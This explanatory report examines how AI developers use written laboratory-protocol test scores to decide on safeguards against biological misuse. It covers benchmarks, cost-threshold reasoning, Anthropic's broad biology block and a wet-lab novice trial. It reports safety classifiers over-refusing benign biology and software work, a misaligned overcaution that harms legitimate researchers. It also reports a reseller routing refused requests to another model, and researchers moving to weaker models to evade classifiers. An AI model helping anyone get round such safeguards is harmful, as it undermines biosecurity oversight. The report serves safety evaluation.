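# When written laboratory-protocol scores justify safeguards against biological misuse of AI

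## What paper scores measure and what they are used to decide

Before developers release a new AI model, they check whether it could help someone cause serious harm with biology. Much of this checking uses written questions about laboratory work, such as what went wrong in an experiment whose protocol (the step-by-step instructions) contains a mistake. The model's paper score is the share of questions it answers correctly, and no one does any laboratory work to obtain it. The bench outcome is whether people working with the model, or machines working under its direction, succeed at the physical task. Developers worry about bench outcomes, but most of their evidence is paper scores.

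The difference matters most in the last weeks before a release, when the company has the model's paper scores but no bench result, because a laboratory trial with people takes longer than the release schedule allows. The company must still decide whether to apply safeguards. These might be filters on biology requests, access for vetted users only, tighter protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run), or a later release date.

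OpenAI faced this choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run code. The company switched the safeguards on while conceding that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give meaningful help. Its reasoning had changed little by September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its testing of that model, rated the model "High" for biology, meaning that it might give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI described the rating as a precaution and added that further wet-lab studies, in which people handle real samples, might overturn it. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, got the same rating in November, although Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that results on the tests for that level had slipped slightly.

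In all these cases, the company is trying to estimate uplift, which is how much the model improves someone's success compared with the other resources they would have, such as a search engine, textbooks or a helpful colleague. Uplift is dangerous if it is large enough to raise the risk of serious biological harm when the model is released without safeguards. A paper score is a proxy for dangerous uplift, measured in its place because doing so is quicker, cheaper or safer.

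### The written tests

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, calls question-and-answer tests of this kind static evaluations. Depending on the format, the model must either select every correct answer from a list or write its own answer, which a grader marks against a rubric listing the points a good answer contains.

The research organisation FutureHouse made ProtocolQA by putting a gross error into each of a set of common published protocols, describing the result that the faulty version would give, and asking how to fix it. The original questions were multiple choice. OpenAI rewrote 108 of them to require a short written answer, so that a model can't recognise the right fix in a list, and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of wet-lab experience. GPT-6 Astra scored 41%, against a comparison figure of 54% from the scientists.

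OpenAI's system cards describe the 54% baseline differently, so it is not entirely clear what it represents. The GPT-6 card gives it as the 80th percentile of the experts, which is the score of a strong individual. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls the same number the "consensus expert baseline", a term OpenAI explains elsewhere as the score from taking the most common expert answer to each question, which is closer to a vote of the whole panel. Models score below 54% either way, but it matters somewhat whether they are being compared with one strong scientist or with the pooled answers of nineteen.

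PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed the 322 questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one, so a blind guess succeeds about one time in sixteen at best. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the newest score, about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly three times the experts' average. The model did equally well on a second version that SecureBio designed to resist shortcuts, which is some reason to think that the score reflects more than test-taking skill.

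OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to address the concern that models may have read ProtocolQA's published protocols during training. It asked scientists to write out protocols they had used themselves and to change several steps of any they had adapted from a publication. For each protocol, the scientists then wrote three short-answer questions about a subtle or realistic mistake and the failure it led to, giving 156 questions on 52 protocols. The benchmark was meant to test tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and seldom write down. A written question can test this only in part, because it already describes the failure, which someone at the bench would first have to put into words.

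OpenAI also tests its models with 60 multiple-choice questions, which it developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The table gives the scores OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

| Test | Answer format | Human comparison | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Short answer, 108 questions | 54% (19 scientists) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
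| Virology Capabilities Test | Select all true statements, 322 questions | 31% (80th percentile, 36 virologists) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer, 156 questions | 36.4% (80th percentile, 12 scientists) | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Gryphon Scientific set | Choose one of four, 60 questions | 80% (experts' most common answers) | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The last column is included because developers train their models to refuse some biology questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. OpenAI therefore reports a second figure that counts each refusal as a success. On the Gryphon questions, this moves the model from well below the experts to well above them. OpenAI acknowledges that a model that refuses more often gets a higher adjusted score, and it attributes some of GPT-6 Astra's large jumps mostly to safety training rather than any gain in ability. SecureBio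 instead drops the refused questions. Its figure for GPT-6 Astra on the virology test works out to about 58%, so the model has three published scores on that test, ranging from 56% to 63%. SecureBio notes that its scores cover only the questions the model answered and don't measure the help a user would get with the safeguards running.

The two short-answer tests also give opposite results, and the model does better against experts on the test that would seem harder. GPT-6 Astra trails the experts on ProtocolQA, which has gross errors in well-known protocols, but beats them on TroubleshootingBench, which has subtle errors in unpublished protocols. A developer who ran only one test could therefore conclude that the model is better or worse at troubleshooting than a good scientist, depending on the test. Part of the explanation may be the small human sample. With 12 people, the 80th percentile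 is roughly the third-best score, and a different 12 people could have moved it by several points.

OpenAI thinks that TroubleshootingBench and the Gryphon set may be close to saturated, meaning that models have little left to gain on them and the scores no longer separate models well. It is considering retiring both. For now, OpenAI still reports ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October for a model built for biologists. These tests apply only to the High level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for the level above it, "Critical", which concerns help to experts with novel threats.

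Harder written tests are arriving. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar and Singhal, 2026) contains 149 tasks based on changes that working scientists made to published protocols, which is closer to daily laboratory work than finding a planted error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the eight other models scored between 34% and 47%. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, though a model's answer to these tasks is still only text.

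### From a written answer to harm

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Steph Batalis (2026) applies two questions from graduate-school journal clubs to results like these: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? ProtocolQA measures whether a model can name the fix for an error inserted into a protocol when the question describes the outcome. Its scores support a claim about finding inserted errors. As Batalis points out, they are not direct evidence that the model can help a user whose own experiment has failed, even if the two abilities overlap.

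The gap between those two claims is only part of the gap between a score and harm. For a model to contribute to a biological attack, it has to produce a correct answer, a particular person has to be able to use that answer as advice, that person has to succeed at the physical work, the successes have to add up to a complete project, and someone has to want to cause harm and do so. Static tests measure only whether the model's answer is correct.

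Giving usable advice is harder than answering a test question correctly, because the question sets out the relevant facts and leaves out most of the irrelevant ones. A novice looking at a failed experiment may not know which facts matter, may describe the wrong ones, and may not be able to tell a good suggestion from a bad one. SecureBio's virologists come closer to testing this when they question a model by hand in open conversation, but unlike a novice, they know what to ask. BioBasicsBench, released with OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* in November 2026, addresses another part of the problem. Its 100 tasks require a model to interpret raw experimental data, on the grounds that older tests use charts and images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

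Success in the laboratory depends on manual skill, equipment and attention as well as on advice. Observing it requires putting people in a laboratory, ideally in a randomized trial that assigns them by chance to work with or without the model and compares their results, as one trial did in 2025. A simulation is the nearest substitute. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights one from Sequitur Research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms from design to interpretation. The model operated the instruments, handled the samples and recovered from mistakes, with no human steering once the run had begun. This tests far more than answering a question does, but it involves no novice and no real samples, and the simulated facility is very well equipped. OpenAI does not yet have a threshold for a worrying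 result on it.

A complete project requires a long series of such successes. The OpenAI card for GPT-5.5 notes that errors compound, so a single weak step can limit the chance of finishing. If a project has ten steps and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the project works about 35% of the time. If nine steps always work and the tenth works 10% of the time, the project works 10% of the time.

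That arithmetic assumes one attempt at each step, but people can try again. A step that works half the time has an 87.5% chance of working at least once in three attempts, provided that the person notices the failures and can repeat the step. This is why troubleshooting gets so much attention in these tests. Help diagnosing a failure is most useful to someone who will try again, so a model that provides it could matter a great deal to the project while making little difference to any first attempt.

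No test of a model can show what its users intend, and the same laboratory skills can serve research or misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a rise from 55.8% to 63.2% on Labwork Bench, a test of linking changes in real protocols to their experimental results, as a benefit to scientists. It reports ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench as evidence about risk. To tell the two uses apart, a developer needs information from other sources about who would have access to the model, what they would want, and what they could already do without it.

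Paper scores can still be useful, as Batalis also accepts. Indirect evidence can be good enough to act on if its relation to the outcome of interest is known. If paper scores are correlated with bench outcomes, models with higher scores tend to bring better results at the bench. If the scores are calibrated, then when a developer uses them to estimate a 70% probability of dangerous uplift, such uplift occurs in about seven cases out of ten. If a score is a bound, it limits the bench outcome from one side only, as it would if a model that cannot answer the questions could never guide a novice through the work.

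### Errors about a model and errors about a request

A developer who acts on paper scores may fail to apply safeguards to a model that gives dangerous uplift (a false negative) or apply them to a model that does not (a false positive). The developer may not discover either error for a long time, because the only direct check is a bench result, which it lacked when it made the decision.

A false positive is an error about a model, whereas a wrongly blocked request is an error about a single question, though people often confuse the two. For example, a filter might wrongly block a student who asks why a routine culture died. This can happen whether or not the model's safeguards are justified, and preventing it requires a better filter rather than a better paper test. SecureBio therefore measures this kind of error with a separate question set, BioTIER, which checks that a model refuses hazardous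 biology questions and answers benign ones.

A High rating can also lead to different safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 High on much the same written tests as its general models, but trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and used no automatic real-time blocking. The main safeguard was restricting access to organisations the company had vetted. If the rating was a false positive, few of the approved scientists will have had requests wrongly blocked. The burden fell on researchers outside those organisations, who could not use the model at all.

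## The costs of the two errors and the probability that justifies safeguards

A developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous can still work out how likely the danger has to be to justify a particular safeguard. This trigger probability depends on how much harm a false positive and a false negative would each do. A faint suspicion is enough if a false positive would do little harm and a false negative would be disastrous, but a burdensome safeguard against a modest loss needs much better evidence.

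### The trigger rule

Suppose a model gives dangerous uplift with probability *p*. If it does, and the developer releases it without safeguards, society can expect to lose an average of *L* a year, counting the many years without an attack. A safeguard costs *C* a year whether or not the model is dangerous, since it obstructs the same students and scientists. If the model is dangerous, the safeguard also averts a part *A* of the yearly loss.

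Without the safeguard, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss is *C* + *p*(*L* − *A*), which is the cost of the safeguard plus whatever harm still gets through. The safeguard is the better choice when *pA* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

*p* > *C* / *A*

So the developer should apply a safeguard when the probability of dangerous uplift exceeds the safeguard's cost divided by the loss it would avert. The total loss *L* does not appear in this condition, so a catastrophe that the safeguard can't prevent does not count in its favour, however large.

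Both *C* and *A* have to include the costs to everyone. A company that counted only its own losses would underestimate both. It would count the customers it loses to a strict filter but few of the deaths in an epidemic. It would also miss some of the harm the filter does to others, such as when a treatment arrives late because researchers had to work with a weaker model.

Doctors make the same kind of decision when they must choose whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) builds on the pair's 1975 rule that a doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds *H* / (*B* + *H*). *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For a safeguard, *H* is the cost *C*, and *B* is the averted loss minus that cost,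 *A* − *C*, so the threshold is *C* / *A*.

The 1980 paper adds the option of running a test first. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, and treat without testing if it is above a higher "test-treatment" threshold. A test is useful only between the two, where its result can change the doctor's decision. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis*, extended the approach to treatments that sometimes fail, which is closer to the position of a developer whose filter lets some harmful requests through.

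### One test and two safeguards

The figures in this example are illustrative. Without safeguards, a model that gives dangerous uplift causes an expected loss of $1 billion a year, and either of two safeguards would avert $800 million of it. The first is a narrow filter that stops a short list of clearly hazardous requests and costs $50 million a year. The second is a broad block on nearly all biology, which costs $500 million a year. The filter is worth having if the probability that the model gives dangerous uplift is above 50/800, or 6.25%, while the block is worth having only if that probability is above 500/800, or 62.5%.

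Suppose the developer initially believes there is a 5% chance that its new model is dangerous. That prior probability is too low to justify either safeguard, but a test result can raise it. The size of the increase depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the result occurs with dangerous models than with harmless ones. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Raising the probability to 6.25%, or odds of 1 to 15, requires a likelihood ratio of 19/15, or about 1.3. Raising it to 62.5%, or odds of 5 to 3, requires a ratio of about 32.

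A rather poor test can have a ratio of 1.3, such as one that flags 95% of dangerous models and 75% of harmless ones. Out of 2,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, it would flag 95 dangerous models and 1,425 harmless ones, so 6.25% of the 1,520 flagged models would be dangerous. That equals the trigger, so the developer would be indifferent between applying the filter and leaving it off. A test that flagged slightly fewer harmless models would justify applying it. To justify the broad block, a test that flags 95% of dangerous models could flag no more than 3% of harmless ones.

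| | Narrow filter | Broad block |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $50 million | $500 million |
| Trigger probability | 6.25% | 62.5% |
| Likelihood ratio needed from a 5% prior | about 1.3 | about 32 |
| Most harmless models a test may flag, if it flags 95% of dangerous ones | 75% | 3% |
| Priors at which the 95%/75% test can change the decision | 5% to 25% | 57% to 89% |

The last row applies Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds, assuming the test is free. If the developer's prior probability of danger is above 25%, it stays above 6.25% even after a clean result, so the developer should apply the filter whatever the test shows. A developer who starts at 40% should apply the filter but not the block, and does not need to run this test.

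No single correlation between paper scores and bench outcomes is therefore enough for every safeguard. A correlation doesn't measure what a safeguard costs or how likely danger seemed beforehand. In the example, the same test is just good enough for the filter but falls short of what the block needs by a factor of 25. Before a developer can apply the rule to a real score, it has to convert the score into a probability, which requires calibration.

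The example unrealistically assumes that both safeguards avert the same $800 million in harm, in which case nobody would pay for the block. Developers consider a broad block because they think it stops harm a filter would miss, so the right comparison is between the extra harm averted and the extra cost. Suppose the filter averts only $300 million because it stops novices but not experts. The block then averts a further $500 million and costs a further $450 million, so the trigger probability for replacing the filter with the block is 90%.

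### What a broad block costs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took that step in June 2026. It had long used classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen a model's traffic, to stop a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. When it launched Claude Fable 5, it set the classifiers to catch most requests about biology and chemistry and pass them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company calls this a fallback. It planned to give a small number of biology researchers access without those safeguards.

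Anthropic was no longer certain that the narrow filter was enough. It was worried about well-resourced malicious actors seeking help with high-risk research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, they predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell of a type used in gene therapy, and they did better than AI models built specifically for protein work. The correct answers were unpublished experimental results, so the models were very unlikely to have memorised them. However, the test covered only prediction on a computer, not laboratory work.

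The block was so broad mainly because Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly. A more precise classifier needed more work, and waiting for it would have delayed general access by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The block restricted users heavily compared with an unguarded release, but far less than a delay would have, because programmers and everyone else outside biology got the model at once. A developer that has already ruled out an unguarded release should compare a safeguard's burden with that of the best remaining alternative.

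The block was almost invisible to most customers, but it removed nearly all of the new model's value to biologists in their own field. Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback, including those for cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives higher figures from outside testers. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

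The safeguards caught some requests that had little to do with hazardous biology. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to plan a rewrite of salmon, his widely used program for analysing RNA-sequencing data, in a different programming language. The safeguards immediately rejected the request and offered him Opus 4.8 instead. Patro had already moved several other programs between the same two languages, mostly with the help of Opus models, and he eventually finished this rewrite too. He lost whatever advantage Fable 5 had over Opus 4.8 on that job and some of the time he had spent writing detailed instructions, which is annoying but a much smaller loss than having no AI help at all.

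Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that other users' sessions stopped mid-task. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune (2026).

The greater harm is that research goes more slowly or never happens. The best evidence of what biologists were missing comes from Anthropic, whose protein design experts used Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, to speed up parts of the drug design process by around ten times. Nine of the 14 protein targets in the study yielded strong candidates for drug design. Anthropic was describing its own product, and most drug candidates never become medicines. But if the gains are even partly real, shutting most biologists out of them for long would be a significant loss.

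On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. It had rewritten the rules for which content the classifier should stop, asked a range of experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. Fable 5 could now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and help more with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model (by then Opus 5), and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

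Wrongly blocked requests, which Anthropic calls false positives, belong in *C*, the cost of the safeguard. They have no bearing on whether the company judged the model correctly in June. Its assessments indicated that Fable 5 could provide significant uplift to a malicious actor. If that is right, applying safeguards to the model was not a false positive, however many harmless requests they blocked.

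A better classifier can therefore help justify a block, just as better evidence can. In the illustrative example, cutting the cost of the $500 million block by 85% would bring it to $75 million and lower its trigger probability from 62.5% to about 9.4%. From a 5% prior, the likelihood ratio needed would fall from about 32 to about 2. The saving for Fable 5 was probably smaller than the drop in fallbacks, because the requests still blocked include professional research, where an answer is likely to be worth more than an answer to a homework question. The new classifier may also miss a little more harm, although Anthropic checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or harmful ends.

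Under the rule, a temporary block needs as much evidence as a permanent one, because the trigger probability is the same. A two-month block imposes a sixth of the burden of a year-long one, but it also averts only a sixth of the year's expected loss. A temporary block does allow time to improve the classifier or run a bench trial, but biologists are still waiting for the full model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the current version, notes that the safeguards still send many biology queries to less capable models, and invites life-science teams to apply for adjusted safeguards.

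### What a missed dangerous model could cost

No AI-assisted epidemics are on record, so estimates of the cost of a false negative have to come from models built on expert judgment. The most useful model for this purpose is in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the research organisation GovAI. The model covers a single scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic.

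Righetti breaks the scenario into six quantities: how many people have various levels of training, what share of them could make such a virus, what share the authorities would catch or stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attempt would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die if it did. He then asks how these would change if AI both coached people in the laboratory and helped them plan an attack. In his model, the number of people able to do the engineering rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1.0% a year. An epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

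This works out at 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion. His estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% range for annual deaths of 146 to 35,000 without the AI help and 1,200 to 305,000 with it. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) reviewed the work. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

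The table below shows how these estimates would change the trigger probabilities in the earlier example. It uses the same costs for the two safeguards, the same assumption that they avert 80% of the loss, and a value of about $8 million per death, which is implied by Righetti's total. The low-end row is only a rough guide because it is calculated by subtracting the bottom of one of his ranges from the bottom of the other.

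| Estimate of the added loss | Added expected deaths per year | Value | Trigger for the narrow filter | Trigger for the broad block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 120 | $1 billion | 6.25% | 62.5% |
| Righetti, low end | about 1,050 | $9 billion | 0.7% | 7% |
| Reviewers' medians | 6,000 | $50 billion | 0.125% | 1.25% |
| Righetti, central estimate | 12,000 | $100 billion | 0.06% | 0.6% |

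Under every published estimate, the probability of danger needed to justify the narrow filter is below 1%. The probability needed to justify the broad block depends more on which estimate is used, and it differs more than tenfold between Righetti's low and central figures. For a developer considering a broad block, disagreement about the size of the loss can matter more than a difference of a few points on a troubleshooting test.

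Two features of Righetti's estimate limit how directly a developer can use it. First, it starts by assuming that a randomized laboratory trial has found that the AI system enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. A developer with only paper scores doesn't know whether its model would produce that result, and the chance that it would is the *p* in the trigger rule. A model might also be dangerous with an uplift well below 10 percentage points, though the loss would then be smaller. Second, the estimate excludes state weapons programmes and non-epidemic attacks, so the total loss from a dangerous model could be higher.

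The five cases of biological misuse described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) belong to that other part of the risk. In these cases, working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, used Claude for research that could also support weapons development. None of the cases involved Fable 5 or a model of its class.

In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a reseller's platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developer had set it up to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

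Another researcher spent several weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The stronger models had stricter classifiers, so all the conversations took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic judged to have given limited, mainly clerical help. In a third case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The classifiers did not block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and the classifiers hardly interfered, since Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential.

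Anthropic treats these cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls to get help with dual-use work, and explicitly not as evidence that an attack is imminent. The cases do not show how large the loss would be or that anyone intended harm. The New York Times, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reported that the company withheld names and countries partly because it was uncertain of the researchers' aims. Anthropic also selected the cases as notable examples, so they are a poor guide to how common such use is. A 30-day sweep of activity associated with adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

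The cases are more informative about *A*, the part of the loss that a safeguard averts. The bird flu case suggests that strict classifiers can reduce the help a skilled user gets by limiting them to weaker models. In the chikungunya case, the blocked requests went to another company's model, so the block may have averted less harm. The toxin cases got through because the filter wasn't meant to cover them. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't both allow beneficial work and prevent harmful work when the two look alike, and that the only safe way to offer frontier biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The toxin cases support at least the first conclusion. The illustrative example's 80% reduction in expected loss might be achievable against novices but optimistic against laboratories like these.

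### Whether a large enough catastrophe justifies any safeguard

If the possible loss is enormous, the probability that justifies safeguards becomes tiny, and arguing about test scores can seem pointless. On this view, a developer should apply every available safeguard to any model that might conceivably help cause a pandemic.

The published figures partly support this argument. With Righetti's central estimate, the probability that justifies even the $500 million block is about 0.6%. A developer with a 5% prior is already far above that, and a clean result on the 95%/75% test would lower the probability only to about 1%, so neither result would change the decision. The rule also calls for an average over Righetti's whole range, which would be higher than the central estimate because the range extends much further above it than below.

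The argument mostly succeeds for safeguards with few drawbacks. A narrow filter that stops obviously hazardous requests, for example, needs hardly any evidence of danger to justify it. But the argument is meant to justify any safeguard on any evidence, and that broader claim is harder to defend.

The losses in these estimates are very large but finite, so some probabilities are low enough to ignore. A developer may reasonably put the chance of dangerous uplift from a small, old model at one in 10,000, which is below even the filter's 0.06% trigger. Anthropic, for example, applied less stringent safeguards to its 2025 models because its evaluations clearly showed that the models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. If any evidence at all were enough to justify safeguards, those evaluations would have been unnecessary, and every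 chatbot ever released would have needed a block on biology.

A huge potential loss also doesn't justify a safeguard on weak evidence if the safeguard would prevent little of that loss. Suppose the loss is $100 billion a year, but anyone blocked can get nearly the same help from another model, so the block averts only 1% of the loss, or $1 billion. If the block costs $500 million, its trigger probability is 50%. This argument is weaker if all the leading developers apply similar safeguards, since users then have fewer alternatives.

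Finally, the safeguard may itself cause deaths. Harvard's Belfer Center treats both errors as national security risks, because overreaching regulation could slow biomedical innovation and weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse. Suppose, as another illustration, that an unguarded dangerous model would cause 12,000 expected deaths a year, and that a broad block would avert 80% of them but cause 1,200 deaths a year by slowing medical research. The block's trigger probability would be 1,200 divided by 9,600, or 12.5%. That is about twenty times the 0.6% that results from valuing the block's cost at $500 million, for a catastrophe of the same size. The figure of 1,200 is a guess. The evidence from Fable 5, faster drug design in one company's tests, suggests that the number is above zero but gives no way to estimate it.

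## What happened when people did the work at the bench

The largest public test of whether AI models help novices in a laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, and 76 had only the internet. Four people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five without.

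Judging by their scores on written tests, the models should have helped much more. One of the models in the trial, OpenAI's o3, had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation group with a researcher on the trial's team. A developer who knew only that score could reasonably have expected o3 to help a novice a great deal. Whether the trial disproves that expectation depends on how much anyone can conclude from four successes against five, and on why almost everyone in both groups failed.

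### How the trial worked

The trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) ran in 39 four-hour sessions. Most participants were undergraduates, about half came from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI, including those who would later work without it. An independent statistician then randomly assigned participants to the two groups.

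The internet group could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, and read discussion forums but not post on them. The organisers blocked AI tools on the devices and the network. Four people in this group later reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. The model group had the same resources plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore tested what the models could contribute without safeguards, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to apply them.

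Participants were given five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. The last task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants were trained only in safety, so they had to find their own protocols, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

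Participants knew whether they had a model, but almost nobody else did. They handed in samples under coded names, and two coordinators who took no part in the assessment shuffled the two groups' samples together before the assessors measured them. The team had registered its main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial began. It lowered the threshold for success at virus production after the trial ended, but before anyone working on the analysis knew who had been in which group.

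The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the separate tasks into one continuous project, and the cloning task was simpler than real cloning often is. But they had only 156 hours, less than four weeks of full-time work.

### What the trial found

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
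|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest was in cell culture, where a gap at least that large in the model group's favour would appear by chance about 6% of the time if models made no difference. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (80% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the team tested only for a benefit and did not adjust for testing several tasks. But people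 with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, which makes some real benefit there more likely.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical further task of the same kind, the estimate was 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The pooled analysis puts the AI group slightly ahead on the core tasks, even though it was slightly behind in the direct count, because the analysis also draws on the more frequent successes in single tasks. It is less reliable than an analysis planned in advance, but it does make a very large benefit unlikely.

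Many participants who never finished a task still got partway through it. The team divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 steps and behind only at the final step of the cloning task. The probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The count of 21 out of 22 somewhat exaggerates the evidence. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that starts well will tend to be ahead at several steps in a row.

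The headline result needs caution mainly because so few participants succeeded. The organisers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and outside forecasters had also expected higher rates than the trial produced. Only about 6% finished, and Active Site notes that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the outcome of the comparison. The model group would have had the higher completion rate with two more successes.

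If models doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The chance would be 73% if models tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%.

A non-significant result would occur about 64% of the time if models doubled the odds and at least 95% of the time if they made no difference, so the likelihood ratio is roughly 0.67. A developer who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should still put the chance of a doubling at about 40%. The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling than the lack of significance alone, since the people with models did slightly worse. Still, the trial is only weak evidence against a modest benefit.

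The trial is more informative about large effects. Righetti's loss estimate assumed an uplift of 10 percentage points among graduates making a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti was also one of this trial's two senior authors, and its 95% interval for the difference on the core tasks ran from 9.9 percentage points worse to 6.9 points better. The virus was easier to make than influenza and the participants were mostly undergraduates, so the comparison is imperfect, but the result is still evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices an uplift that large within eight weeks.

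### Similar models on written tasks

Novices gained far more from models of the same generation when they worked on a computer than when they worked at the bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), people with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study covered eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Participants could use models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

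The novices with models outscored experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI help. Models improved accuracy on seven of the eight sets. For the long virology tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper each task was based on. They think this probably reduced the measured benefit, since people without models already had the most useful source.

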